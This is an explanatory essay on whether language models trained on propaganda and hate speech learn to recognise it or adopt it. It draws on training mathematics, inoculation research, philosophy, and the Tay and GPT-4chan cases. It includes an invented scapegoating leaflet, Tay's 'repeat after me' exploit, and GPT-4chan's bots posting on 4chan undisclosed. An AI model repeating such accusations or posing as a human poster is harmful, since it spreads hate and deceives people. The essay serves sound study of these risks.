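# Can an AI learn from propaganda and hate speech to recognise and reject them without adopting them?

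## What it means for a model to learn from a harmful text

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing that covers much of the written record of human culture. The collection therefore contains propaganda and hate speech, both in the original and quoted in histories, court judgments and news reports.

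Researchers disagree about how learning from propaganda and hate speech affects a model. It may teach the model what propaganda looks like and what its makers want, but the model may also pick up some of the attitudes in the text. "Learning" can mean several different things here, and in practice a model can do one without the others. The terms "propaganda" and "hate speech" also have more than one meaning.

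### Propaganda, hate speech and toxicity

*Propaganda & Persuasion* (Jowett and O'Donnell, 2015) gives a standard definition of propaganda as a "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" to get a response that serves the propagandist. The Latin root means little more than to sow or to spread, and the Vatican used the word in 1622 when it founded a congregation for propagating the faith. The word later lost its neutrality because of the Church's campaign against Protestantism.

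Scholars still disagree about whether propaganda has to be deceptive or intentional. The French theorist Jacques Ellul counted nearly all biased messages as propaganda, even when their authors were unaware of the bias, and held that propaganda uses truth as well as half-truth. The psychologist Leonard Doob offered a definition in 1948 but by 1989 had decided that a clear-cut one was "neither possible nor desirable". Jowett and O'Donnell count John Ford's wartime film *The Battle of Midway* as propaganda, although it showed real combat, came from a known source and told no lies. On their definition, a model can't recognise propaganda by fact-checking alone, because a completely accurate message can still qualify. The deciding feature is the sender's purpose, which the text seldom states.

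The usual reference point for hate speech is the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*, which defines it, following the UN's own strategy, as communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group because of who they are, for instance their religion, ethnicity or gender. International law has no universal definition, according to the same page. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* explains that one is hard to reach because a definition can rest on the harm that speech does, the ideas it conveys, the kinds of words in it, or the damage to its targets' dignity, and each basis covers different speech. A definition based on words would exclude a slogan telling an ethnic group to leave the country, because it contains no slur, but would include a group's own use of a slur it has reclaimed. The philosopher Alexander Brown concludes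 that the term is "systematically ambiguous" and that the search for a single meaning is futile.

Definitions of hate speech vary in research practice too. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) collects 20 definitions from papers, platforms, official documents and chatbots, and breaks them into 14 elements. Nearly all the definitions include a form of communication, a target and some hostile content. To separate hate speech from merely offensive language, the researchers also require the hostility to concern a characteristic that the speaker ascribes to the whole group. Only some of the definitions mention consequences or allow that hate speech can be implicit.

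Toxicity is a third thing, and many experiments on language models measure it in place of the other two. It means rude, hateful or threatening language as an automatic classifier scores it. The most common classifier has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. That covers plenty of swearing with no group in view. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found serious trouble with treating its scores as a measure of hate:

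- The classifier sees a short text without its speaker, target or conversation. It tends to mark replies that oppose hate as hateful, and in Jigsaw's own early tests it gave a high score to a harmless sentence in which a man says he is gay.
- It systematically misses implicit hate speech, which depends on background knowledge.
- The score, a number between 0 and 1, does not correspond to severity or to how many people would object. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without notice. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 of them moved from toxic to non-toxic.

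Of those papers, 29 used Perspective to filter training text and 61 used it to evaluate models. Hartmann and colleagues point out that when one study does both, whatever the classifier misjudges is missing from both the data and the evaluation. Perspective's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

An invented example shows that the three terms do not always apply together. During a war, bread runs short in a city, and a ministry prints a courteous leaflet for the majority population. The leaflet gives a true figure for the fall in flour deliveries, then falsely claims that families of a religious minority have been hoarding flour in a warehouse, and ends by asking readers to note which of their neighbours look well fed. It is propaganda on Jowett and O'Donnell's definition and hate speech on the UN's. The Stanford Encyclopedia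 of Philosophy calls this combination "propagandistic hate speech", which members of one group often address to each other about another group. The leaflet contains no slur, threat or profanity. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes this kind of implicit hate speech as discriminatory intent without the overt vocabulary. A toxicity classifier would quite possibly score the leaflet as clean, and might well give a worse score to an angry reply from one of the accused families.

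### Pretraining and post-training

Suppose the leaflet is in the training collection. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The developer cuts every document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. Training then pushes down a single number, the loss:

loss = sum over all tokens of −log p(next token | preceding text)

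The actual next token adds about 0.7 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights, the model's billions of internal numbers, in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch.

The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so the negative logarithms of the token probabilities add up to the negative logarithm of the document's probability. A training step on the leaflet therefore makes the whole leaflet more probable, and a step on a historian's rebuttal does the same for the rebuttal. The formula has no term for whether a text is true or whether anybody endorses it.

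Izzo (2026) explains in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* that, for a model that could represent any function, the loss is lowest when every predicted probability equals a frequency in the training data.

p(token | preceding text) = count(preceding text followed by token) / count(preceding text)

If an opening phrase occurred 200 times in the collection and was followed 150 times by a word blaming the minority, the ideal predictor would give that word a probability of 0.75. Real models match this ideal only in part. Izzo compared the Pythia models, an open family of up to 12 billion parameters, with counts from their own training data, using a sample that balanced short and long, rare and frequent strings. The models matched the counts almost perfectly for about 20% of the sample, and agreement generally rose with scale and training, but a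 long tail of strings showed large differences.

These frequencies depend on the preceding text. The same accusation tends to lead to more accusation after a ministry's letterhead, but to a correction after a phrase like "the ministry falsely claimed that". A model that distinguishes the two settings has a lower loss than one that blurs them. Izzo notes that a string of even 20 tokens will seldom occur more than once in such a collection, and there is no count for a string that never occurred. Most of what users type does not appear in the collection, so the model has to generalise, and the dispute is about how it generalises from hateful text.

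Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a base model to an author who has to work out the psychology of many characters, which they call personas. The assistant that users talk to is one of these personas, and later training refines it.

That later training goes by the name of post-training. *Select and Improve* (2026) writes out its two usual objectives. In supervised fine-tuning the developer supplies prompts x with example answers y, and training maximises

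sum over examples of log p(y | x)

which is the pretraining loss with the sign reversed, applied to answers that somebody chose. In reinforcement learning the developer supplies prompts and a reward function R, and training maximises

sum over prompts of the expected value of R(x, y), with y drawn from the model's own answers

In the simplest case, the reward R is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for any other. Reinforcement learning can only score answers that the model produces during training. If no prompt concerns the leaflet or anything like it, reinforcement learning doesn't directly teach the model what to say about it, though training on other subjects may carry over.

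Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the data and every intermediate stage. Its pretraining ran on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the whole family of models at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of that. The gap in training time is smaller. Base training for the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days and post-training took about nine, partly because the team ran each post-training step several times to find good settings. The two stages are also not cleanly separated, since Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in a "midtraining" phase before post-training began.

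### Training on a text and reading it in context

A model can also read the leaflet in context, when a user pastes it into the prompt and asks about it. This leaves the weights unchanged. The leaflet can influence every answer in that conversation, but it is gone from the next one unless someone pastes it in again. Training on the leaflet, by contrast, changes the weights by a tiny amount for one document, and that change is present in every later conversation with every user.

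The two routes also differ in how well a model can use the information. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave models the same information either in the prompt or through further training, then tested what they could infer from it. The models generalised more flexibly from the prompt, with some exceptions. Trained models can fail at inferences as simple as reversing a relation. A model trained on "the ministry printed the leaflet" may therefore do poorly when given a description of the leaflet and asked who printed it, yet answer the same question easily when the sentence is in its prompt. Adding such inferences to the training data narrowed the gap.

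*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) measures both routes on the same scale, in bits, by how much a text improves the model's prediction of an answer. Part of the gain is information about the question. Another part, which the paper calls "prior repair", is a correction to the model's general expectations about its outputs, and a text can supply this even when it holds no information about the question. The result is an abstract one about prediction and doesn't involve hate speech, but it gives a precise sense in which a text can change what a model tends to produce on a subject the text never mentions.

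Putting a propaganda leaflet in a model's prompt therefore tests something different from putting it in the training data. Whether a model repeats the ministry's line when the leaflet is in its prompt does not establish whether it learned anything lasting from the thousands of similar leaflets in its pretraining data.

### Four results of learning

A model trained on the leaflet and others like it could learn any of four things.

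A model trained on a ministry's propaganda leaflet could learn to report the leaflet's claims. If a user asks how the ministry explained a shortage, the model answers that the ministry accused a religious minority of hoarding flour.

Learning from the leaflet could mean becoming able to imitate it. For example, if a film-maker wants a second leaflet in the series as a prop, the model can write one with a true figure at the top, the same courteous tone and the accusation in the middle.

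Recognition is harder to achieve. Suppose a model reads an unlabelled text it has never seen before, from another country and another decade, in which a civic association regrets that newcomers have taken the coal. A model that recognises the propaganda points out that the hardship is real, that the association offers no evidence against the newcomers, and that blaming them serves the association's interests.

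A model may also learn a disposition to act on the leaflet even when nobody has mentioned it. A pupil asks why bread was short that winter, and the model replies, as plain fact, that the minority hoarded the flour. Or an official asks for draft rationing rules, and the model includes extra inspections for that minority's households. When a model's dispositions or stated beliefs move towards those of a text, the model has adopted the text, at least in part. The answer to the pupil might come only from a false belief, if the leaflet was the only account of that winter in the training data, but the rationing rules are harder to excuse.

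These results can occur separately. A model may recite the warehouse story but fail to identify what is wrong with the coal story. It may write the film prop on request and still give the pupil a sound answer. Some common observations are therefore weaker evidence than they look. When a base model continues the leaflet in the same spirit, it shows that it can imitate, but it would continue the historian's rebuttal just as readily, so neither continuation reveals much about its disposition. A refusal is also ambiguous, since the model might have recognised the purpose of the request or merely reacted to a single word. Better tests of adoption give the model no cue to play the propagandist and look at what it says or does as the assistant.

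The question, then, is whether a model trained on propaganda and hate speech can learn what such texts say and how to recognise new ones without also becoming disposed to act on them. Whether it can imitate them is a separate question. A model that can write the film prop could be misused, which is a real problem, but a novelist can write one too without sharing the ministry's opinions. Rejecting such texts takes a little more than recognising them, because the model must also base its answer on what it recognised, for example by telling the pupil that deliveries had fallen and that the ministry blamed a minority for it.

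There are three main views. The first is that a capable model learns from harmful texts what the writers wanted and why that conflicts with its own goals, and that this understanding protects it. The second, opposing view is that training on a text shapes what a model tends to do, regardless of what the model understands about the text. The third is that the outcome depends on the text's role in training, above all on whether it is evidence of how the assistant itself behaves or of how someone else does.

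## The case that understanding protects a model

Some people expect a capable model to handle hateful text as an intelligent person brought up among bigots often does. Such a person may work out that the prejudice makes no sense, and also how the neighbours came to hold it. A model has read far more than any person, including a great deal of what historians and psychologists have written about prejudice, so on this view it should do at least as well. The comparison runs several claims together, and they are easier to assess separately:

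1. To predict manipulative text well, a model has to represent what the author is trying to achieve.
2. A model that represents the author's aim can tell that the text is manipulative.
3. A system with settled goals judges what it reads against those goals.
4. The model's own goals conflict with the aims of propaganda and hate speech.
5. Therefore a capable model can see why such a text conflicts with its goals, and it will reject the text.

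The conclusion that understanding protects a model follows only if the model's goals conflict with propaganda, a premise that is easy to leave out. The argument is also supported by the premise that the human record contains refutations of propaganda as well as propaganda.

### From prediction to intent

Take the ministry's leaflet about the bread shortage. Its opening, with a true figure for flour deliveries, could just as well open a relief office's notice. A model that has read that far will predict the rest better if it keeps track of who might be writing and why:

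p(next sentence | text so far) = sum over aims of p(aim | text so far) × p(next sentence | aim, text so far)

Inferring an author's aim helps a model predict what comes next, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that nine in ten notices with this opening come from relief offices and one in ten from a ministry looking for a scapegoat. The next paragraph begins with a remark about "certain families", which 2% of relief offices and 30% of scapegoating ministries would make. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the author is a scapegoater rises from 0.1 to about 0.63. If scapegoaters go on to make an accusation 60% of the time and relief offices 1% of the time, the model should now give an accusation a probability of about 0.38. A model that ignored the remark would give it 0.07. If the accusation comes, the loss is about 1.0 for the model that used the remark and 2.7 for the one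 that ignored it. Pretraining offers an enormous number of chances to reduce loss in this way, so it favours anything inside the model that works like an estimate of the author's aim.

Something can work like an estimate of an aim without being one. In the example, the only clue was the phrase "certain families", and a model could simply learn that the phrase tends to come before accusations. That shortcut would fail on the civic association's regrets about coal, which use other words, so a good enough predictor needs something more general. We can't determine from the formula how good the predictor must be, or whether any existing model is that good.

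Inferring an author's intent is most useful for detecting manipulation when the author is cynical. The ministry knows that the warehouse holds no flour, and under Jowett and O'Donnell's definition, its purpose makes the leaflet propaganda. A model that has inferred this purpose has most of what it needs to recognise the leaflet as propaganda. But plenty of hate speech is sincere. A man who believes the warehouse story and copies it out to warn his neighbours intends to inform them, so even a model that inferred his intentions perfectly would find no deceit. To object to his copy, the model needs the information that the story is false, or a standard for how to speak about groups of people.

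### Refutations and the annotated *Mein Kampf*

The premise about refutations helps with the sincere believer. A collection that includes the leaflet may also include the record of the trial that revealed the minister's private memo about the empty warehouse, a historian's table of flour deliveries, a satirical song about the ministry and the testimony of a family that fled. A model trained on all of this doesn't have to work out for itself that the story was a lie.

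There is some evidence that answering extremist messages affects people. *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation*, a systematic review, pooled 11 randomised trials of messages designed to counter extremist ones. On average, the counter-messages reduced risk factors for violent radicalisation by 0.38 standard deviations, a small effect, and the trials measured rather different outcomes.

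For a model, though, refutations have two weaknesses. They tend to target well-known propaganda, so an obscure provincial leaflet may have none. The model also has to connect a refutation to the propaganda it answers. The two are usually separate documents, such as a leaflet and a trial record, and trained models can miss even simple inferences. A model could therefore learn to continue both documents without applying the verdict to the leaflet.

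German historians have published Hitler's *Mein Kampf* with rebuttals on the same page as the text. The book had sold 12 million copies, and after 1945 the state of Bavaria used its copyright to block new printings. The copyright expired at the end of 2015, and on 8 January 2016 the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich published an annotated edition. It runs to almost 2,000 pages with more than 3,500 annotations, according to Bahners (2017), in *An Unnecessary Undertaking?*, an essay that questions whether the edition was needed. According to the Institute's *Hitler, Mein Kampf*, the notes are meant to explain how Hitler's theses arose, what his aims were, how much support his ideas had, what they led to after 1933, and how present knowledge counters them. A model would need to know much the same things for understanding to protect it.

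German officials evidently thought the notes made a difference. The Local reported that the justice ministers of the German states agreed beforehand that unannotated copies should stay banned, but reached no firm decision on annotated ones. Jewish groups were divided. The edition sold 85,000 copies in its first year, according to The Forward's *Hitler's 'Mein Kampf' Sells 85,000 Copies in Germany*, but sales figures don't measure the book's effect on its readers.

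The parallel holds insofar as the edition gives a reader both the doctrine and the case against it. It fails because the reader knows which sentences are Hitler's and which are the editors', and presumably wants the notes. Mund (2016), in *Demystifying "Mein Kampf"*, describes a six-kilogram set that sells for 59 euros and is better suited to a library than to a train journey. If a developer put the whole edition into a pretraining collection, training would raise the probability the model assigns to Hitler's sentences as well as to the commentary. Researchers can test directly whether placing reasons next to a harmful text prevents a model from adopting it.

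### Milton, Mill and the reader who is already formed

The idea that people should meet bad ideas openly is much older. In *Areopagitica* (1644), Milton attacked Parliament's order to suppress "scandalous, seditious, libellous, and unlicensed" printing. He refused to praise virtue that had never been tested, and admired the person who could "apprehend and consider vice with all her baits and seeming pleasures, and yet abstain". This fairly describes what one would want from a model, which is to understand a propaganda leaflet fully, including why it appeals to people, without adopting its views.

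However, the abstaining depends on the reader, and Milton was writing about people who already had a conscience and a religion when they opened the book. He thought that trial would purify them. He also did not trust open encounter with every belief, and the study guide LitCharts points out that he was unwilling to tolerate "popery".

John Stuart Mill's argument is about knowledge more than virtue. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that", because someone who can't answer the other side has no ground for preferring his own. This applies quite well to models. A model that had never met propaganda accusing people of hoarding would have trouble explaining to a pupil what was wrong with it, however fair-minded the model was. But Mill confined his principle of liberty to people "in the maturity of their faculties". A model partway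 through pretraining is closer to the children he excluded, because training is still forming its judgement, partly from the propaganda itself.

Research on extremist media gives some support to the idea that its effect depends on what people are already like. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes*, another systematic review, pooled experiments on a single exposure to radicalising content, with 3,196 participants. The average effect on radical attitudes was 0.08 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. In the samples where researchers had also measured aggressiveness as a personality trait, exposure affected the more aggressive participants slightly more. Only one of the studies showed people an actual propaganda film, and a single film is very little material compared with a pretraining collection.

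### Inoculation experiments

Psychologists have tested a claim close to Milton's. Inoculation theory holds that a weak dose of a bad argument prepares people to resist a strong one, much as a vaccine prepares the body to resist a disease. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, describes inoculation as a warning that somebody is going to attack a belief, together with a refutation given in advance. Researchers also call this prebunking.

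The early experiments used beliefs that almost nobody disputed. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, gave 168 American students short texts about four health truisms, for instance that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. Some texts gave arguments for the truism, while others mentioned two objections and refuted them. Before or after this defence the students read an attack on the truism, and at the end they rated their belief on a 15-point scale. Belief averaged 12.44 with no text at all and 9.94 after an attack without any defence. With a defence, the averages were:

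| Defence | Attack with the refuted objections | Attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting arguments only | does not apply | 10.49 |
| Refutations only | about 12.2 | about 9.8 |
| Both | 11.87 | 11.47 |

Refutations alone protected students almost completely against the objections they had seen refuted, but not at all against new ones. Supporting arguments added little by themselves but made a large difference when combined with refutations. In two earlier studies, refutations alone had also helped against new objections, but the attack came days later. McGuire suggested that people spend such an interval finding reasons for a belief they have never had to defend. If he was right, part of the protection comes from the reasoning that worried believers do afterwards, and it's hard to see what corresponds to that in pretraining. The pattern in the table also suggests that a model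 that has learned the standard replies to well-known propaganda may rebut new propaganda poorly unless it has also learned positive reasons for treating people fairly.

McGuire had published the first inoculation experiment with Demetrios Papageorgis, also in 1961. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues repeated it with 679 students in the Netherlands in *Sixty Years Later* (2023). The students read refutations, supporting arguments or nothing, and two to seven days later they read an attack on two truisms. Belief fell by 1.40 points among those who had read refutations, 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. The advantage of the refutations works out at roughly 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. But on one of the truisms, about antibiotics, students who had read refutations did not do significantly better than those who had read nothing.

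The inoculated students' belief weakened less, but it still weakened. Fransen and colleagues had also excluded 188 people whose belief scored below 10 at the start, because they had little belief to protect. That was sensible for a study of resistance, but it makes the result hard to apply to a model, because the students firmly held the belief before they read any attack on it, while a model has no beliefs when pretraining starts.

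In more recent trials, people learn to spot techniques instead of answering particular arguments. This training is more relevant to the leaflet, because a reader who knows how scapegoating works could also recognise it in the coal story. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested 90-second videos about five techniques on 5,416 Americans, who then judged invented social media posts. The videos improved recognition of the techniques by 0.28 (scapegoating) to 0.68 (false dichotomies) standard deviations. The scapegoating video did not significantly improve people's judgement of which posts to trust or share, perhaps because the control group already spotted scapegoating fairly well.

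The researchers also ran two of the other videos as advertisements on YouTube. They asked 22,632 users, about half of whom had seen one, to name the technique in a headline. The effect was much smaller there, equivalent to four or five percentage points if about half of the users would have answered correctly anyway.

Researchers disagree about whether such training improves people's judgement. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that people got better at telling reliable from unreliable news without becoming more distrustful in general. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a preregistered study in India of a game in which players act as fake news producers, found no significant improvement.

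Even when people can recognise a technique, they may not use that knowledge unless somebody asks them to. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested the video about emotional language from the 2022 trials in four experiments with 3,832 participants. They showed it partway through a simulated social media feed and did not tell participants afterwards to look out for manipulation. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts, by 0.16 standard deviations, only when the feed consisted entirely of invented posts about that one technique. The effect on sharing disappeared when the feed contained real posts, or invented posts with other techniques mixed in.

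A trial with hateful material found a similar split. In *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, Lewandowsky and Yesilada (2021) showed half of 591 British residents a five-minute video about misleading rhetoric that never mentioned Islam. Everyone then watched either an Islamophobic or a radical-Islamist film that the researchers had made. Whichever film they saw, people who had watched the training video rated it less reliable (1.95 against 2.30 on a five-point scale) and agreed with it slightly less. It is encouraging that one general lesson worked against two opposed kinds of propaganda. But the training made no difference when viewers chose what to watch next from a list of milder and more extreme titles. The researchers suspected that viewers had not seen the list as running from mild to extreme.

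These experiments give some support to the argument about recognition, because people do learn general techniques and apply them to new material. They give much less support to the claim that recognition leads to rejection. An assistant with the same gap could correctly name the scapegoating when a user pastes in the leaflet, then draft rationing rules with extra inspections for the minority's households.

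### Understanding without motivation

David Hume gave a general reason to expect such gaps in 1739, when he argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act because it can only show people how to get what they already want. On this account, a person can know that a society condemns cruelty, and can explain why, and still not care. The ministry's copywriter, for example, is good at his job because he understands the leaflet better than any of its readers, including what it will do to the families it accuses.

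*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes a similar claim about machines. Its orthogonality thesis holds that, with some caveats, nearly any level of intelligence could go together with nearly any final goal. If that is right, a model could become extremely good at understanding propaganda without its goals improving.

The thesis refutes the simplest form of the argument, in which intelligence guarantees rejection, but not the numbered version, which takes the model's goals as a separate premise. The thesis is also about which minds are possible, and a possible mind may be an unlikely result of training on human writing. Someone could accept the thesis and still think that this kind of training usually produces decent goals. They would need evidence about the training, because the model's intelligence isn't enough to show that its goals are decent.

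Some philosophers reject Hume's view and hold that anyone who fully grasps a moral reason is moved by it to some degree. That wouldn't be enough to support the simple form of the case either. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write about moral reasons, and a model might do that very well without fully grasping those reasons.

### Where the rejecting goals come from

A harder problem for the argument is where the goals come from. People who reject propaganda usually do so with values they got from somewhere else, such as a family or a religion. A model begins pretraining with random weights and no values. Any goals it gets from pretraining come from the same collection that contains the leaflet, and the loss treats the leaflet and the rebuttal alike. If the assistant is one of many characters that a model learns to write, as Anthropic's persona account holds, then the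 model learns the assistant's character and the propagandist's from the same text.

So the argument needs to explain which goals form first, and why those goals would lead a model to reject propaganda. Reading order can't explain this, because developers generally shuffle the documents in pretraining, so a model doesn't read the humane texts first. If humane goals come to dominate, the explanation must lie in the collection of documents or in later training.

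One possible explanation is that people have written an enormous amount about why propaganda and persecution are wrong, and much ordinary writing takes this for granted. Propaganda from different countries also conflicts. Two governments at war each blame the other's people, so their particular accusations might partly cancel out in a large collection of text, while a rule such as "don't punish a family for what a stranger did" appears across many subjects and places. This is plausible, but the habit of blaming outsiders is also widespread, and a model could learn that as the general lesson.

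Condemnation is also uneven. It is heaviest for propaganda whose makers lost, and it can be sparse for prejudices that nearly everyone shared when the texts were written. *On Liberty* says that even people who sometimes hear their opinions disputed put "unbounded reliance" on the ones that everyone around them shares. A model in pretraining has only the documents in the collection to learn from. If nearly every document from a certain period takes the inferiority of some group for granted, counting documents will favour the prejudice.

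The other explanation is that developers train the goals separately. In post-training they can reward an assistant for treating the minority fairly, whatever the balance of opinion in the collection. This largely answers the charge of circularity, because the standard comes from people outside the collection. But it also means that the protection comes from the trained goals, and understanding only helps the model apply them to new cases. How much post-training can change is a separate factual question.

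Even if post-training works well, timing remains a problem. When a model trains on the leaflet, the goals that are supposed to make it reject the leaflet mostly don't exist yet. Even if they did, ordinary pretraining has no step at which a model could reject a text. A historian who finds the leaflet repellent can close it with her opinions unchanged, but pretraining adjusts a model's weights to make the leaflet more probable even if the model internally represents it as propaganda.

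A defender of the argument can reply that this adjustment needn't affect the assistant. Training could make accusations more likely only after a ministry's letterhead. The model would then have learned more about ministries without forming a worse opinion of the minority. This is possible, and the formula for predicting from an author's aim shows why a good predictor would tend to keep the two separate. But the argument from understanding doesn't show that the separation is complete.

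### What the argument establishes

If all the premises hold, there is good reason to expect that a post-trained model can read an unfamiliar propaganda leaflet in its prompt, work out what the writer wants and decline to go along with it. The model already has its goals by then, and reading a prompt does not change the weights that encode them. For texts in the pretraining data, the argument supports the weaker conclusion that the finished model has the means to recognise and reject what it learned from them. It might still have picked up tendencies that show only on subjects with no obvious link to propaganda.

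Most of the premises are empirical. The exception is the claim that a system with settled goals judges what it reads against them, which is nearly true by definition, though whether a particular model has settled goals is also an empirical question. To find out whether models represent intent or just a stock of telltale phrases, researchers need texts with unfamiliar wording, like the coal story. They can measure how well models recognise manipulation in much the same way, with unlabelled examples. The claim that a model's goals conflict with propaganda needs a test that never mentions propaganda, such as the official's request for rationing rules.

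## The case that exposure shapes a model

Training a model on a propaganda leaflet changes the same weights that later produce its answers. People who argue from this that exposure shapes a model can accept that models recognise propaganda. But they claim that recognising a text doesn't stop a model from learning to produce what is in it, and that some of this learning carries over into the model's general behaviour.

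### Why a model can't decline an update

In its simplest form, one step of pretraining on a document d changes the weights θ like this:

new θ = θ + η × g(d)

Here g(d) is the gradient of log p(d), the direction of change in the weights that raises the document's log-probability fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. For a small step, the effect on any text e is approximately

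change in log p(e) = η × g(e) · g(d)

The dot product g(e) · g(d) is positive when the two texts pull the weights in a similar direction. If e is the leaflet itself, the dot product equals the squared length of the gradient, which can't be negative, so the step makes the leaflet more probable. (Real training averages over many documents and rescales the steps, but the tendency is the same.)

Now let e be an answer that blames the minority when the pupil asks why bread was short. The dot product could then have either sign, and much of the disagreement is about its size. People who hold the exposure view expect it to be positive fairly often, because the leaflet and the answer share a subject and a claim, and the same weights produce both. People who think that understanding protects a model expect it to be close to zero, because a capable model has learned to treat a ministry's letterhead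 and a pupil's question as different settings.

The formula has no term for the model's assessment of the document, but the model's existing predictions do affect the size of the step. At each token, the update raises the score of the actual token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model had given it. This factor is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01, and 0.1 for one with a probability of 0.9. So a model that predicts propaganda well changes less when trained on another leaflet, but only because it already makes such text probable.

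Pretraining even weakens a model's tendency to avoid repeating propaganda. Suppose a model internally represents a propaganda leaflet as a lie, and this makes it assign a slightly lower probability to the accusation that comes next. Because the accusation does appear in the training text, the lower probability raises the loss, and the training step weakens whatever lowered the probability. The model might keep this tendency in other settings, but it loses some of it when predicting text like the leaflet.

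Training by reward is different, because the model writes the answers itself:

new θ = θ + η × R(x, y) × gradient of log p(y | x), with y drawn from the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it generates itself, so what it learns depends partly on its existing dispositions. If it almost never blames a minority group, there are almost no such answers to reinforce, even if a careless developer has chosen a reward that would favour them. Supervised fine-tuning is closer to pretraining in this respect, because someone else chooses the answers.

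### Acting on a description

The leaflet consists mostly of statements and has no examples of an assistant treating anyone badly, so it isn't obvious how training on it could affect an assistant's behaviour. One possible route is out-of-context learning, in which a model uses something it learned in training even though the prompt doesn't mention it.

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested this with seven invented chatbots. One of them, Pangolin, from an invented company called Latent AI, was described as answering every question in German. The researchers fine-tuned base models on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of Pangolin's answers. Then they gave the models questions in English and asked how Pangolin would reply. A model passed if it replied in German.

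Training on 300 copies of the same sentence about each chatbot didn't work. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored at most 6% across the seven tasks, compared with 2% without this training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 different phrasings, the score rose to 17%. Larger models did better. When the prompt named only the company, the model had to combine two separate documents, and the best score was 9%, although GPT-3 models answered mostly in German with one version of the prompt. Even the smallest models could recall the descriptions, which was much easier than acting on them.

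The scores are low, but the effect of rephrasing matters for propaganda. A campaign puts the same accusation into speeches, posters and schoolbooks, which resembles the 300 phrasings more than the 300 copies. Propaganda also tells people how a good citizen treats the accused. Some researchers worry for the same reason about fiction in which AI systems turn on people, since those stories describe how an AI behaves.

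Still, the prompts asked how Pangolin would reply, so a model that answered in German was imitating Pangolin from a description, which falls short of adoption. The experiment also used fine-tuning on a small, artificial set of documents, with little other material to dilute the descriptions.

A further experiment by Berglund and colleagues comes closer to showing adoption. They trained LLaMA-7B by reward to write film reviews as Pangolin, with up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German, which the prompt never mentioned. Models trained on the descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 steps. Control models, whose training data lacked only those descriptions, never earned the German bonus. Afterwards, the models that had earned it tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. So a description can determine which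 behaviour a model tries, and reward can then turn that behaviour into a habit that no longer depends on the description. This weakens the contrast between pretraining and training by reward, because the text a model has trained on affects which answers it produces and can be rewarded for.

The same paper also has evidence for the other side. Berglund and colleagues attributed conflicting descriptions of chatbots to two invented news outlets, and had other documents in the training set agree with one outlet more often. When those documents agreed with that outlet at least 75% of the time, models recalled its version in 92% to 100% of cases. A model can therefore learn which sources to believe, at least when recalling facts. But it judges them by how well they agree with the rest of the training set. If nearly every document from that winter repeats the story about the warehouse, the ministry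 will look like the reliable source.

### Tay, GPT-4chan and RealToxicityPrompts

In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot it expected to improve by talking to people, on Twitter. Within a day Tay was posting abuse, and the company took it offline. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blamed a coordinated attack by some users on a vulnerability that the company's filters and user studies had missed. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), a student newspaper, reported that users could make Tay repeat any message by writing "repeat after me", which requires no learning. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that Tay went on to produce racially charged tweets of its own, which may have involved learning. Microsoft did not explain how Tay learned from its users, so the case is poor evidence for either side.

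GPT-4chan's training is much clearer. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on posts from /pol/, a board on the forum 4chan known for racism and conspiracy theories. Mellor (2022), in Fortune, put the data at 134.5 million posts from three and a half years. Kilcher, who called the model good "in a terrible sense", then had bots running it post on the same board. They wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, according to the online magazine The Gradient. Many users were confused at first, and they identified the bots mainly by how often they posted.

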